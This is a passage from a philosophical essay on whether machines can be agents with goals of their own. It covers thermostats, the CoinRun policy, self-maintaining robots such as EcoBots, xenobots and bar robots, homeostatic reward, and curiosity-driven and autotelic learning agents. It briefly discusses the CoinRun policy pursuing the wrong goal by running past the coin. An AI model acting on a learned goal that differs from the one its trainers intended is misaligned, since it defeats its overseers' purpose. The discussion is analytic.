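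Kenton and colleagues also apply the test to a thermostat whose heater has been altered to cool the room. Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 degrees, and the room is at 18 and loses a degree an hour when the device is off. With the device on, the room used to gain a degree an hour, but now it loses three. The thermostat registers that the room is too cold and switches the device on. It fails the test because it never switches the device off, even as the room falls to 15 degrees, then 12, then 9.

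If a learning program replaces the thermostat and gets more reward the closer the room is to 20 degrees, it too will switch the device on at first. But a room at 18 degrees now falls to 15 after an hour with the device on, and only to 17 with it off. If training continues, the program will learn to leave the device off in a cold room, and perhaps to use it in a hot one, so it passes the test.

But once engineers stop the training and freeze the policy, the learner is in the same position as the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but not, in general, the policy it produces. The CoinRun policy was frozen when it ran past the coin, and it had no memory of earlier pictures that might have helped it adapt, so by their test it was not an agent. Butlin would still count it as one, because its outputs resulted from the right kind of learning.

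The test also gives odd results for older cases. Ashby's homeostat seems to pass, since it found new settings after he reversed one of its connections. But if serine became poisonous, a single *E. coli* would probably keep swimming toward it, and only natural selection would change the behaviour of later generations.

Kenton and colleagues can handle such cases by including the process that created the system. Designers who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. They consider it important that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But here the designers do all the adapting, so we have no reason to call the thermostat itself an agent.

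### Where the agent stops

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every such verdict depends on choices that the system itself doesn't settle. They start from the conditions in Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, count adapting to a goal as a separate condition from having one, and look for a choice behind each:

| Condition | What somebody has to choose | Example |
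|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Where the system ends | A stick may count as part of the person who is using it |
| Source of action | Which causes to include in the description | One description may reveal an agent where another reveals none |
| Having a goal | What makes a goal meaningful | We could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill |
| Adapting | Which changes in behaviour count | A policy varies its outputs, but it may be a single fixed rule |

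For trained programs, they are right about at least the first row. Nothing inside the finished CoinRun network adapts, but something does if we draw the boundary to include the training procedure. A similar problem arises within a program, where the random-number generator could count as part of the agent or of its surroundings. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that for many learning algorithms this choice doesn't change what the software does. We therefore can't find the correct boundary by watching the software run.

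Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary, though they acknowledge that they have no formal proof. This claim is harder to accept, because some boundaries are better than others. A cell makes the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, which gives any observer a good reason to draw the boundary there. And once we have fixed a boundary and decided what counts as adapting, it is a fact that the thermostat doesn't adapt to the altered heater.

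In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung gives each system a profile rather than a single verdict. The profile rates how goal-directed and autonomous the system is, and how well it can affect the world directly, plan for the long term and act for reasons. The CoinRun program would score fairly well for goal-directedness within its game, but poorly for long-term planning and acting for reasons. These scores describe the program better than a yes or no does, although people could still disagree about each one.

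### Trainers and natural selection

The CoinRun program's trainers chose its reward, so even someone who accepts that it was a minimal agent may deny that its goals were its own. But natural selection shaped animals' goals in a similar way, a comparison Langosco and colleagues also make. Selection favoured whatever left more descendants, yet people generally care more about things like food and love, which usually went along with having descendants, much as moving right went along with reaching the coin. Nobody concludes that a woman's love of rich food belongs to natural selection rather than to her.

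The CoinRun program strengthens this reply. When a program does what its trainers wanted, we can explain its goal by pointing to theirs, but these trainers wanted it to collect the coin. Still, a goal doesn't become the program's own just because nobody else wanted it. In October 1944 the American submarine *Tang* sank after one of its own torpedoes circled back and hit it. The crew hadn't wanted that, but it wasn't the torpedo's goal either. Unlike the torpedo, the CoinRun program kept avoiding obstacles as it ran the wrong way. That makes it reasonable to say the program had the wrong goal and had not merely broken down, but it doesn't settle whose goal it was.

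The comparison with evolution also overlooks that natural selection gave many animals the ability to keep learning, as well as things to pursue. The bird that learned to eat red pellets can learn to avoid them if they start to taste foul, and its sense of taste is tied, though imperfectly, to what its body needs. In CoinRun, the reward was a number that the training procedure used to adjust the network. The finished network doesn't receive that number, even when the character touches a coin, so it cannot learn to do something else when running right no longer earns the reward.

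## Robots built to keep themselves running

Nothing happened to the CoinRun program when it ran past the coin. Its trainers could have stopped, restarted or deleted it, and it is hard to see how any of this would have been worse for the program than reaching the coin. A bacterium that keeps swimming away from sugar, by contrast, dies. Some biologists and philosophers conclude that a system acts on its own behalf only if things can go well or badly for it. Engineers have built several machines that come closer to meeting this condition by regulating, feeding, repairing or enlarging themselves.

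### Jaeger's three differences

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that no algorithm is an agent, even one that controls a robot body, because algorithms differ from organisms in three ways. He had already argued, with Roli and Kauffman, that algorithms cannot find truly new uses for things.

Organisms make themselves, so their basic goal, to stay alive, comes from their own organisation, whereas people have to give an algorithm its goal and a computer to run on.

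Organisms also do not separate software from hardware. Engineers keep the two apart so that one computer can run any program. In a cell, genes specify the enzymes that read and copy the genes, and those enzymes fold into working shapes only in conditions that the whole cell maintains. Unlike a program, which runs just as well after being erased and reloaded, a cell has to keep working in order to exist.

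The third is that organisms live in what Jaeger calls a large world, where they must find out what matters before they can solve any problem. An algorithm operates in a small world, where its code, data and target already determine what can matter. He argues that a robot body doesn't change this, because people supply the rules that turn sensor readings into code and code into movement, whereas a cell grows its own receptors.

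Some of these differences matter more than others. Walter's tortoises had no software, only tubes, relays and motors, yet they were no closer to being alive than robots that run programs. Separable software explains why deleting a program matters so little, but it can't be what keeps machines in general from being agents.

The third difference has a similar weakness. Jaeger credits even a bacterium with solving the problem of relevance, since it distinguishes food from poison. But this ability comes mostly from natural selection. A single *E. coli* inherits receptors for serine and cannot decide that something else matters more, so it seems no more able to determine what is relevant than a robot whose designers chose its chemical sensors. Jaeger can answer that the cell makes its receptors and the robot does not make its sensors, but that answer repeats the first difference.

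Engineers recognise a practical version of the large-world problem. In *Online Adaptation of Autonomous Robots*, a doctoral thesis that Roli supervised, Baldini (2026) argues that robots are confined to factories and similar places because they can't deal with unexpected situations. He proposes letting robots modify their own behaviour while running. That would give them more operational autonomy, but a robot could adapt very well and still have nothing at stake.

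Most of the argument therefore rests on self-production. Jaeger concedes that programs can simulate self-production and that some already do, including programs whose operations rewrite their own rules. But he thinks such a simulation would always be incomplete, and that a truly general artificial intelligence, if anyone ever creates one, will come from a biological laboratory.

### A robot that relearned to find the light

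In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), Di Paolo applied the principle of Ashby's homeostat, built half a century earlier, to a simulated robot that steered toward lights. The robot's controller was a network of simulated neurons, each with limits on its activity. A neuron's connections stayed the same unless its activity went outside those limits, in which case they changed until the activity came back within them.

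Di Paolo used artificial evolution to produce the controllers. In this method, a program scores many candidate controllers, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. Di Paolo scored them on how well the robot approached a series of lights and how well its neurons stayed within their limits.

He then swapped the robots' left and right vision. If a robot turns left when its left sensor receives more light, the swap makes it turn right, away from a light on its left. Ashby described the same fault in the aeroplane with reversed ailerons. At first the robots could no longer approach the lights. In most cases this drove the neurons outside their limits, and the connections started to change. After a long period of bad steering, the robots approached lights again. They also eventually recovered from drastic changes in the strength of their sensors and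 motors.

The rule for changing connections depended only on each neuron's own activity, not on light. Light-seeking came back because selection had favoured controllers in which bad steering disturbed the neurons' activity and good steering stabilised it. *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007) reports that only some of the evolved robots had this link.

An animal that stops finding food gets weaker, no matter what anyone selected it for. In the simulation, a different score could have linked calm neurons with darkness, and the robots would then have relearned to avoid light. Leaving their activity limits also did not harm the simulated neurons, but a real neuron can die if it is overactive for too long.

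Di Paolo and Iizuka consider it too optimistic to think that designers could succeed by interfering less, simply selecting robots for exploring indefinitely and leaving them to find their own ways to keep their batteries charged. They describe a robot that had to find a goal it could not see from a distance. A light stood beside the goal in half the cases and far from it in the other half, so the robot needed to learn which case it was in. When robots scored only for reaching the goal, they evolved a fixed habit, such as always going left, that worked half the time. Elio Tuci and two colleagues obtained robots that learned, but this took more thought from the designers, who had to award extra points for approaching the light in the early generations and withdraw them later.

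### Robots that run on dead flies

Di Paolo's robot existed only in a computer, so it never used up anything. Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues at the University of the West of England in Bristol built a physical robot, EcoBot-II, that got its electricity from dead flies (*Energetically autonomous robots*, 2006). It carried eight microbial fuel cells containing bacteria from sewage sludge. As the bacteria broke down the flies, the bacteria released electrons, which flowed through a circuit to a second electrode and combined there with oxygen and hydrogen ions to form water.

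The current was too weak to run the motors continuously, so capacitors stored the charge. When the charge reached an upper threshold, the robot moved toward a light, measured the temperature and sent the reading by radio. When the charge fell to a lower threshold, the robot stopped and waited. With one fly in each of its eight fuel cells, it ran for up to 12 days and transmitted about every 14 minutes, or roughly 1,200 times in total.

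EcoBot-II could not catch food or get rid of waste. People put the flies in, moistened the electrodes every morning and replaced lost water. *EcoBot-III* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010) describes a more self-sufficient successor, designed to collect food and water, digest the food and expel the waste. It ran for seven days on sludge, until a mechanical failure required human help.

Melhuish and colleagues call a robot energetically autonomous if it can stay viable for long periods without falling so short of any vital resource that it cannot recover. They count NASA's solar-powered Mars rover *Spirit* as an example. The definition covers part of what a bacterium does when it swims toward food, since the bacterium must also replenish what it needs to stay active, but it leaves out how the bacterium makes and replaces its own parts.

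The EcoBots depend on bacteria for their metabolism, but cows also depend on microbes to digest grass, and nobody thinks this makes a cow less of an agent. The more important difference is in how the food is used. A cow turns what the microbes leave it into muscle, bone and skin, while the flies only powered EcoBot-II's circuits. EcoBot-III could not use the sludge it was fed to repair a broken part. Its power supply is remarkable, but the robot still "performs the task we design it to do", as Ieropoulos told Scientific American.

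### Machines that absorb other machines

In *Robot Metabolism* (2024), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues at Columbia University worked on the robot's body instead of its power supply. Their building block is a bar that extends from 28 to 43 centimetres and has its own batteries and a magnet at each end. One bar can only crawl forward and backward, but several can join into larger robots.

Six loose bars started on a sloping, carpeted course. Three formed a triangle and three a star, and the two shapes then joined into a flat diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned on an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick. Converted to centimetres per minute, the speeds that Wyder and colleagues measured on a 10-degree downward slope were:

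| Shape | Bars | Speed | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bar | 1 | 9.7 | Crawls in a line |
| Triangle | 3 | 2.3 | Steers round obstacles |
| Tetrahedron | 6 | 10.9 | Topples onto obstacles |
| Tetrahedron with stick | 7 | 18.2 | Moves faster |

The last shape was 66.5 per cent faster than the one before. It covered less ground in each crawling cycle, but a cycle took 16 seconds instead of 36. Growing did not always make a robot faster, since the triangle was much slower than a single bar. The measurements excluded the times when a robot got stuck.

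The robots could also replace a part. A bar whose battery runs low contracts and lets go of its neighbours. In one demonstration, a tetrahedron toppled over twice to get into position and attached itself to a fresh bar. Its old walking stick then shut down in this way and rolled away down the slope.

A person steered the bars in every physical experiment, using a keyboard to send commands or start prewritten routines. Folding into a tetrahedron was especially hard. Over 37 attempts, the team moved and tilted the obstacle and flattened the carpet while the operator learned the controls, and after the last adjustment it took six tries to succeed. The team also ran 2,000 simulations, each 20 minutes long, in which the bars received random commands. The diamond with a tail formed in 44.3 per cent of them. Perhaps bars acting at random could still grow if they had long enough, as Wyder and colleagues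 infer, but the tetrahedron never formed in more than 600 hours of simulated time.

"Robot metabolism" requires that physical help come only from robots made of the same components, and that only energy and ready-made robots or robot parts come from outside. An operator may still send commands from a keyboard, because that is not physical help, and people may do the manufacturing. A bacterium breaks down sugar and builds enzymes and membrane from the pieces, whereas a tetrahedron made of six bars adds a seventh that people have already built from over 200 dollars' worth of materials.

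### Robots made of frog cells

One way round the manufacturing problem is to build robots from living cells, which make themselves. In 2020, Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Joshua Bongard announced xenobots, clumps of cells less than a millimetre across. A computer program evolved the designs in simulation. Blackiston then shaped clumps of cells from embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, to match them. Heart muscle cells contracted and pushed the clump along, and skin cells gave it structure. The xenobots lived for a week or more on yolk stored in their cells, and closed up after being cut.

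In 2021 the researchers made xenobots from skin cells alone. These xenobots swam by beating tiny hairs. Later that year the researchers reported that swimming xenobots pushed loose frog cells into heaps, some of which became new xenobots. The loose cells had to be in the dish already, much as the loose bars had to be on the carpet.

Xenobots partly fit Jaeger's prediction about biological laboratories. They heal, consist of cells that produce their own parts, and can die, so if they count as robots, some robots have something to lose. But their movement had little to do with their survival. In the first xenobots, body shape and beating heart cells determined where they went, and they did not seek food. A xenobot in a dish would have lasted about as long if it had stayed still, whereas a bacterium swims toward sugar and uses it to stay alive. By the 2009 conditions, a xenobot's healing is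 a better candidate for agency than its movement, although researchers designed it to move.

### Reward as reduced need

EcoBot-II followed the same routine whether it had plenty of food or almost none. An animal's interest in food, by contrast, depends on how much it has eaten. The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin built this dependence into reinforcement learning in work published in 2011 and 2014. In their theory, an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its ideal internal state.

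With a single bodily quantity, such as energy, the idea needs only three terms. The set point is the level that the body should have, the drive *D* grows with the distance from the set point, and

reward = *D* before − *D* after.

Suppose the set point is 100 and a meal adds 10. The drive could be the distance itself or, to make large deficits more urgent, the distance squared:

| Level before the meal | Level after | Reward using distance | Reward using distance squared |
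|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 10 | 300 |
| 90 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 95 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 110 | −10 | −100 |

At 80, the meal halves the deficit. At 100, the target level, the same meal creates an error, so the reward is negative. Squaring the error also explains why a very hungry animal works harder for a meal than a slightly hungry one.

If later rewards count for less, a creature can't gain reward overall by starving itself and then recovering. Using plain distance, going from 100 down to 60 loses 40, and going back up earns 40. But if a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much, as in the coin example, the recovery earns only 36, and the whole trip loses 4. Keramati and Gutkin proved more generally that, with this kind of discounting, collecting the most reward is the same as keeping the discounted total of future drive as small as possible.

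Their model also allows for anticipation, whereas a thermostat responds only after the temperature has changed. For example, alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature, and rats that have had repeated injections learn to raise it in advance when a cue signals another injection.

A robot that ran on this principle could respond to its own condition, unlike the finished CoinRun network, which never received its reward. If the robot's controller receives its energy level, the robot can go to the charger when the level is 20 and ignore it when the level is 100. But a designer still has to choose the set point, and if she set it at 0, the robot would earn reward by draining its own battery.

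### A need or a picture of one

If a simulated robot's energy level is the number 20 in a computer's memory, a programmer can end its shortage of energy by changing the number to 100, because being fed in the simulation just means having a high number. Changing a real robot's battery gauge to 100 adds no charge, and the robot would pass the charger and soon stop. Only the real robot's gauge can be wrong about how much energy the robot has, which is some reason to think that only the real robot needs energy.

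A functionalist would object that the simulation can include consequences. The programmer could write it so that the robot slows down when the number is low and is deleted when the number reaches zero. If needing something only means that a system cannot continue without it, the simulated robot would really have needs, just as the program that imitated a clerk really did add.

This reply overlooks how easily the programmer could take the consequences away again by removing the line that deletes the robot at zero. Everything else would run as before. Nobody can remove a cell's dependence on food in this way, because the cell is made of processes that use the food. Di Paolo and Iizuka's definition of autonomy includes a related requirement, precariousness, which means that the separate processes would run down without the organisation of the whole. They also distinguish a real instance of something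 from a model, which can explain it by leaving most of it out.

The battery-powered robot does need energy, but only in the limited sense that a car needs petrol. If the battery runs flat, the robot can sit on a shelf for a year and start again when somebody charges it. Being able to stop and restart does not by itself distinguish the robot from living things, because tardigrades, microscopic animals that live in moss and water, can dry out, almost cease their metabolism for years and revive when they get wet. But an active tardigrade has to keep replacing its own parts, and no robot of this kind does so, whether it is switched on or off.

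We could rank machines by how much of each one depends on what it does. Nothing physical in Di Paolo's robot depended on what it did. In EcoBot-II, the power and the living bacteria did, and in a tetrahedron that sheds a dead bar, a small part of the body did.

### Vulnerable bodies and feeling

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed deliberately making robots more vulnerable. They observed that engineers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but don't ask whose goals they are. Living things have a goal of their own, homeostasis, which means keeping the body in a condition compatible with life. According to Damasio's long-standing theory, in creatures with minds, feelings such as hunger and pain reflect how well the body is maintaining homeostasis, and so give the creature a reason to care what happens.

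Man and Damasio therefore suggested building robots from soft materials, with sensors spread throughout. Armour protects a robot but gives it little information about its condition, whereas a soft skin can detect pressure, heat or a small tear early enough for the robot to withdraw. They thought a machine that regulated such a body might acquire a source of motivation and an equivalent of feeling.

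They tested a small part of this with Hartmut Neven in 2022. Their program sorted pictures of handwritten digits or clothes, and what it classified could raise or lower its learning rate, so its mistakes could damage its ability to learn. When they kept changing which label belonged to which kind of picture, the program adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. This is evidence that vulnerability can be useful, but a learning rate is another number that a programmer can reset.

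The argument is weakest where it moves from regulation to feeling. Tortoises that veered away from bright lamps and neurons that returned to their limits were regulating something, but few people think they felt anything. Damasio's theory is about what feelings do in creatures that have them. Showing that anything with a body to regulate will also have feelings would take a further argument, and Man and Damasio cautiously promised only equivalents of feelings.

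Whether a machine without feelings could care about anything depends on what we mean by caring. A being can have something to lose without feeling anything when it is harmed. People born unable to feel pain burn themselves or break bones without noticing, but they have as much to lose as anyone else. If the organisational account is right, a bacterium also has something to lose, because it can fail by its own standard whether or not it feels anything.

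Responding to a loss is different from minding it. Certain brain injuries leave people able to report pain but not bothered by it, so feeling pain isn't enough for minding it. These patients seem to lack both the feeling of being bothered and a readiness to do something about the pain, and a robot that withdraws its hand has at most the readiness. Noë presumably meant caring that includes both when he denied that computers have concerns of their own.

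A robot that cared only about its own survival would also be a poor copy of a person. Caring might start with having a vulnerable body, but much of what people care about does nothing to keep them alive. Parents run into burning houses to save their children, and a football supporter can be miserable about a match that has no effect on her health.

### Habits that keep themselves going

Concerns of that sort suggest that something other than metabolism could sustain itself and set a standard of success. Di Paolo and Iizuka define autonomy in a way that allows for this, and think it may be possible to build an autonomous machine that doesn't produce its own body. They use a simulated robot to show that just adding a part that sets a robot's goals would not be enough to make it autonomous. Their robot caught falling circles and avoided diamonds, or did the reverse, depending on a signal.

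At first the signal came from outside, and the best robots succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time. Di Paolo and Iizuka then added a small oscillating circuit that set the signal according to its own rhythm and what the robot saw. The robot now switched between circles and diamonds in a way an observer might call capricious. But the circuit could just as well have operated the robot by remote control from another room. Much the same could be said of a hunger variable that determines when an otherwise unchanged robot eats.

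Their alternative builds on the robot with the swapped sensors. The new robot could approach either of two lights, and each light had its own range of neural activity. The neural connections changed only when activity was outside both ranges. Approaching one light was meant to keep activity in that light's range, which would keep the robot approaching it until some disturbance let it settle on the other light. No single part of the controller contained the preference, so nobody could move the preference to another room. Di Paolo and Iizuka still regarded the robot as only a model of autonomy, far from actual autonomy.

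Matthew Egbert and Xabier Barandiaran extended this idea in 2014 with a simulated robot that formed habits. Its controller strengthened patterns of sensing and moving that the robot repeated and let unused ones fade, so a habit lasted only while the robot kept using it. According to the resulting theory of sensorimotor autonomy, a creature's habits can support one another and form an identity that it maintains by acting, even though its metabolism keeps it alive. A pianist who stops practising, for example, loses part of this identity without becoming less healthy.

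Basing autonomy on self-sustaining habits suits machines better than basing it on metabolism. A program that simulates digestion digests nothing, but a real robot whose controller formed such habits would actually perform them, and they would fade if it stopped. It isn't clear, though, that losing a habit would be bad for the robot. Nail-biting also sustains itself, and a person might be glad to lose it. A defender can reply that whether a habit is good or bad for someone depends on how it fits with their other habits, so nail-biting may be bad for someone who plays the guitar. That makes sense for a person with thousands of connected habits, but the simulated robots had only a few.

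Habits that merely persist can even be a sign that something is wrong. Di Paolo and Iizuka observe that robots evolved to reach a target tend to stay close to it afterwards. An animal's activities usually end when it succeeds, gives up or fails. It may then have no definite goal for a while, and a chance sound or sight can start it on something new.

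## Robots that choose what to practise

A robot that stays beside its target does so because its designers gave it no other goal. A kitten, by contrast, will often leave a ball once it has worked out how the ball rolls, and try something else. Since the early 1990s, some computer scientists and roboticists have tried to give machines a similar curiosity, so that they decide for themselves what to practise. If acting autonomously requires choosing one's own goals, these machines are better candidates for autonomy than the torpedo or AlphaGo.

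### A robot dog on a play mat

In the Playground Experiment, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner put an AIBO, one of Sony's robot dogs, on a baby's play mat with some toys and gave it no task (*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, 2007). The robot could turn its head, crouch and bite, or swing a foreleg, but could not walk. Its sensors detected whether a toy was in view, something was in its mouth or something was swinging in front of it. It could bite one toy and knock another, but its program did not specify which movement worked on which toy.

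Before each movement, the robot predicted what its sensors would register afterwards. It usually picked a kind of movement for which its predictions had recently been improving, though it typically picked at random 35 per cent of the time.

In one typical run, the robot began by trying every movement about equally often and rarely touched anything. Then it almost stopped biting and hitting, and just looked around. Next it bit in all directions, then swung its leg in all directions, mostly at nothing. It then moved its gaze around one of the toys for a while, before concentrating on biting the toy it could bite, and finally on hitting the one that would swing.

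Each run took nearly a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand of the robot's movements and trained a program to predict their results. They used it as a simulated playground and ran the robot's software there 200 times. The robot reached a period of repeated successful biting in every run, and one of successful hitting in 78 per cent. Only 34 per cent of the runs followed the full sequence, with looking first and aimless biting and hitting before the well-aimed kind. In one unusual run the robot concentrated on hitting before biting, and in another, well-aimed hitting came before everything else.

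Nobody programmed this order, but it partly reflects the body the designers chose. The robot needed two numbers to control where it looked, three to bite and four to hit. It usually moved from activities that needed fewer numbers to those that needed more.

In another version of the experiment, described in *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) added a second AIBO. They let the first robot make sounds and programmed the second, the "adult", to imitate those sounds whenever the first was looking at it. The first robot again progressed from aimless to well-aimed movements, and ended up making sounds at the adult and listening to the imitations. It had no programmed preference for company and at first treated the adult no differently from the toys. Oudeyer and Kaplan accept that this was a primitive vocal exchange and not language.

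### Learning progress

The robot's preference was for learning progress, which is the fall in its prediction error over time:

progress = average error before − average error now.

Oudeyer and colleagues typically averaged the last 26 errors and compared the result with the same average 15 trials earlier. Suppose the robot has three activities to choose from:

| Activity | Error before | Error now | Progress |
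|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a blank wall (mastered) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Watching people walk past (random) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Biting a toy (learnable) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

It picks biting. If its error there later levels off at 0.1, biting will score 0 as well, and the robot will move on.

Some earlier curious machines sought out whatever they predicted least accurately, so in this example they would watch passers-by indefinitely. Oudeyer and colleagues imagine such a robot repeatedly running into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce.

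The robot also had to measure progress separately for each kind of activity. If it stopped watching people and looked at the wall, its error would drop from 0.9 to 0.1, although it had learned nothing. The program therefore sorted the robot's experiences into groups and kept a record of errors for each. It started with one group and split any that grew too large, so that similar results tended to end up together.

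A simpler simulation suggests that the method works. A wheeled robot could make sounds that affected a toy. Some sounds made the toy move at random, some made it jump to the robot, and others made it stand still, so its distance from the robot depended on how the robot drove. The robot first practised the easy case, in which the toy jumped to it, then practised driving while the toy stood still. It mostly avoided the sounds that made the toy move at random. It learned the effects of its driving about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that picked its movements at random.

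Oudeyer and colleagues call this preference a drive in the same sense as the drives to maintain food and heat. But an animal can eat enough, and it dies if it never eats. The robot was programmed to keep its learning progress as high as possible, and having nothing left to learn would not have harmed it.

### Agents that invent goals

The Playground robot practised movements one at a time, picking each because its predictions about it were improving, and its successful bites were a by-product of this practice. It did not choose goals in a strict sense, because nothing in its program represented having the toy in its mouth as a result to achieve.

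Later researchers built goals into their agents. Cédric Colas and colleagues use the word "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate their own goals and learning signals. Their survey, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020, published in a journal in 2022), does not count programs as autotelic if they can reach many goals but get them from outside.

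*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) gives such an agent three parts. One part picks a goal at the start of each attempt, the policy selects outputs to suit that goal, and a reward function checks whether the agent has reached it. For example, the agent might pick "red block on top of blue block", move its arm, and give itself a reward of 1 if the red block ends up on the blue one and 0 otherwise. In CoinRun, people decided that the coin was worth 10, but here the reward depends on a goal the agent has picked.

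An agent like this could collect plenty of reward by picking only goals it can already reach, so it also needs a rule for choosing goals. If the rule favours learning progress, easy goals soon lose their value. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes the result as a curriculum the agent makes for itself, from easier goals to harder ones.

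Language models made it practical for agents to choose from far more goals. The agent in *MAGELLAN* (2025) estimates its learning progress on goals described in words, and judges goals it has hardly tried by how similar in meaning they are to others. It mastered every goal in a large set. To go further, an agent needs new goals, and *HERAKLES* (2025) explains that many agents stall at this point because the new goals become more complex, so each takes longer to master than the last. The paper proposes learning at two levels, with a high-level policy that relies on a low-level one for skills the agent already has.

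### Practice in 2026

In Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, a language model looks at a simulated scene and suggests tasks for a robot arm. The program scores each suggestion as

novelty × 4*r*(1 − *r*),

where *r* is the estimated success rate of the skills that the task needs. The second factor is 1 when *r* is 0.5, 0.36 when it is 0.9, and 0 when success is certain or impossible. Other language models then write code for the chosen task, check the result, try again if it failed, and save code that worked.

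This rule differs from learning progress. If a task succeeds half the time purely by luck, the second factor stays at 1 however long the robot practises, and only the falling novelty score makes the robot move on to another task.

On tasks it had not practised, the system succeeded 43.8 per cent of the time in one simulator and 38.0 per cent in another. A simpler system that had not played succeeded 23.2 and 21.0 per cent of the time. Playing may not explain the whole difference, because the new system also checked its work more elaborately. The benefit of playing is clearer in a third simulator, where the simpler system did 8.9 percentage points better once it could use the saved skills. Even so, the system that had played failed most of its tests, and it succeeded at opening things in only 20 per cent of trials.

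In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a real robot arm practise with cubes, a bowl, a drawer and a mug. A language model that could interpret images identified which of eight tasks were possible, and the system favoured those the arm had recently failed at. If only two tasks were possible, and the arm had succeeded at the first 90 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, their weights would be 0.1 and 0.6, so the system would pick the second six times out of seven.

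Over five runs, average success rose from 55 to 71.9 per cent. In one six-hour run, people had to step in 30 times in 456 attempts, mostly because the arm had dropped something in an awkward position. The tasks came in pairs, such as opening and closing the drawer, so finishing one made the other possible and nobody had to tidy up after each task.

If the tasks were chosen more freely, this rule could leave the robot stuck practising an impossible one, because that task's weight would stay at the maximum of 1. Fang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing eight tasks that the arm could already do to some extent. The system in *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) builds its own practice tasks in simulation, but bases them on tasks from an existing dataset.

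### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left much more to the machine. They connected a coding assistant, running the language model Claude Opus 4.7, to a simulated body on an island with 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. They ran 13 copies for 30 hours each. A program prompted the assistant to begin, and to continue whenever it stopped, but gave it no task. The island reset every hour, but the assistant's notes remained.

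The agents built towers, climbed hills, bowled the rock at cubes and spelled out words. One lost the ring in the sea and arranged cubes into a heart as a memorial. Another checked its record of 50 juggling catches, found that the cube had never really left its hands, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

They also learned things that were useful later. The island had only enough cubes for two five-cube towers, but throwing the rock hard enough produced more cubes. When Cloos and colleagues asked for as many of these towers as possible, eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with two of 13 newcomers. Erasing one agent's notes about the rock cut its average from six towers to two. Six agents discovered that a block goes much higher if they throw it in mid-jump, which the island's designers had not known.

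The notes could also hold an agent back. One agent had wrongly recorded that it couldn't stack cubes reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers erased that note. Another never noted how to jump onto a platform, so it never stood on one and spent most of its time laying out pictures on the ground.

It is less clear where the goals came from. A file described the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without this file, but leaving it out does not remove any preferences the language model acquired in training. The model also did not invent the ideas of bowling and memorials. Cloos and colleagues argue that the behaviour can't be just a replay of training examples, because the agents learned about a world that was new to them. That is good evidence of learning, but an agent can learn new facts while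 pursuing goals that came from its instructions or training.

Borrowing goals from people is not a decisive objection to a robot's autonomy, since children also get goals such as bowling from other people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that language models choose goals differently from people, but this matters little here because an odd choice can still be the chooser's own.

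### Choosing a goal and choosing a drive

A more serious objection is that the robots' designers decided what makes a goal worth choosing. Oudeyer and colleagues chose learning progress, and Fang and colleagues chose recent failure. The very small robot in *tinyDSM* (2026) generates its own goals, but its designers wrote the formula that ranks them by multiplying novelty, progress and difficulty. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) calls this "proxy teleology", because the standard of success stays outside the system. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) also accepts that an agent's goals always depend on its implementation or prompt, even if it is prompted only to pursue long-term creative impact.

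But infants didn't choose to be curious either. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nature doesn't define a reward function for organisms, so evolution must have given them preferences of some kind. A drive that came from elsewhere can still give someone goals of their own, as a woman's love of rich food can, but this doesn't show that the robot's goals are its own.

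A drive can give someone an end other than satisfying that drive. People lose interest in a crossword after solving it, but we don't conclude that they only wanted learning progress. They wanted to solve the crossword, and curiosity explains why. Someone who takes the train to Leeds, by contrast, has chosen only a means, and she would take the bus if the train stopped going there. The Playground robot similarly gave up an activity once it stopped bringing progress, but this doesn't show that it chose the activity only as a means.

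This defence works only if the system has the end in question. It fails for the Playground robot, which did not represent a bitten toy as something to achieve. It works better for an agent that picks "red block on top of blue block" as its end and rewards itself only for achieving it. Such an agent chooses its ends in a modest sense, although a fixed rule determines which ones it prefers.

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, treat autonomy as a matter of levels. A robot may find its own way to a goal that people have set, or divide that goal into smaller ones. At the highest level they describe for artificial systems, people assign it only the task of learning as much as possible. They reserve the setting of final goals for human, or full, autonomy.

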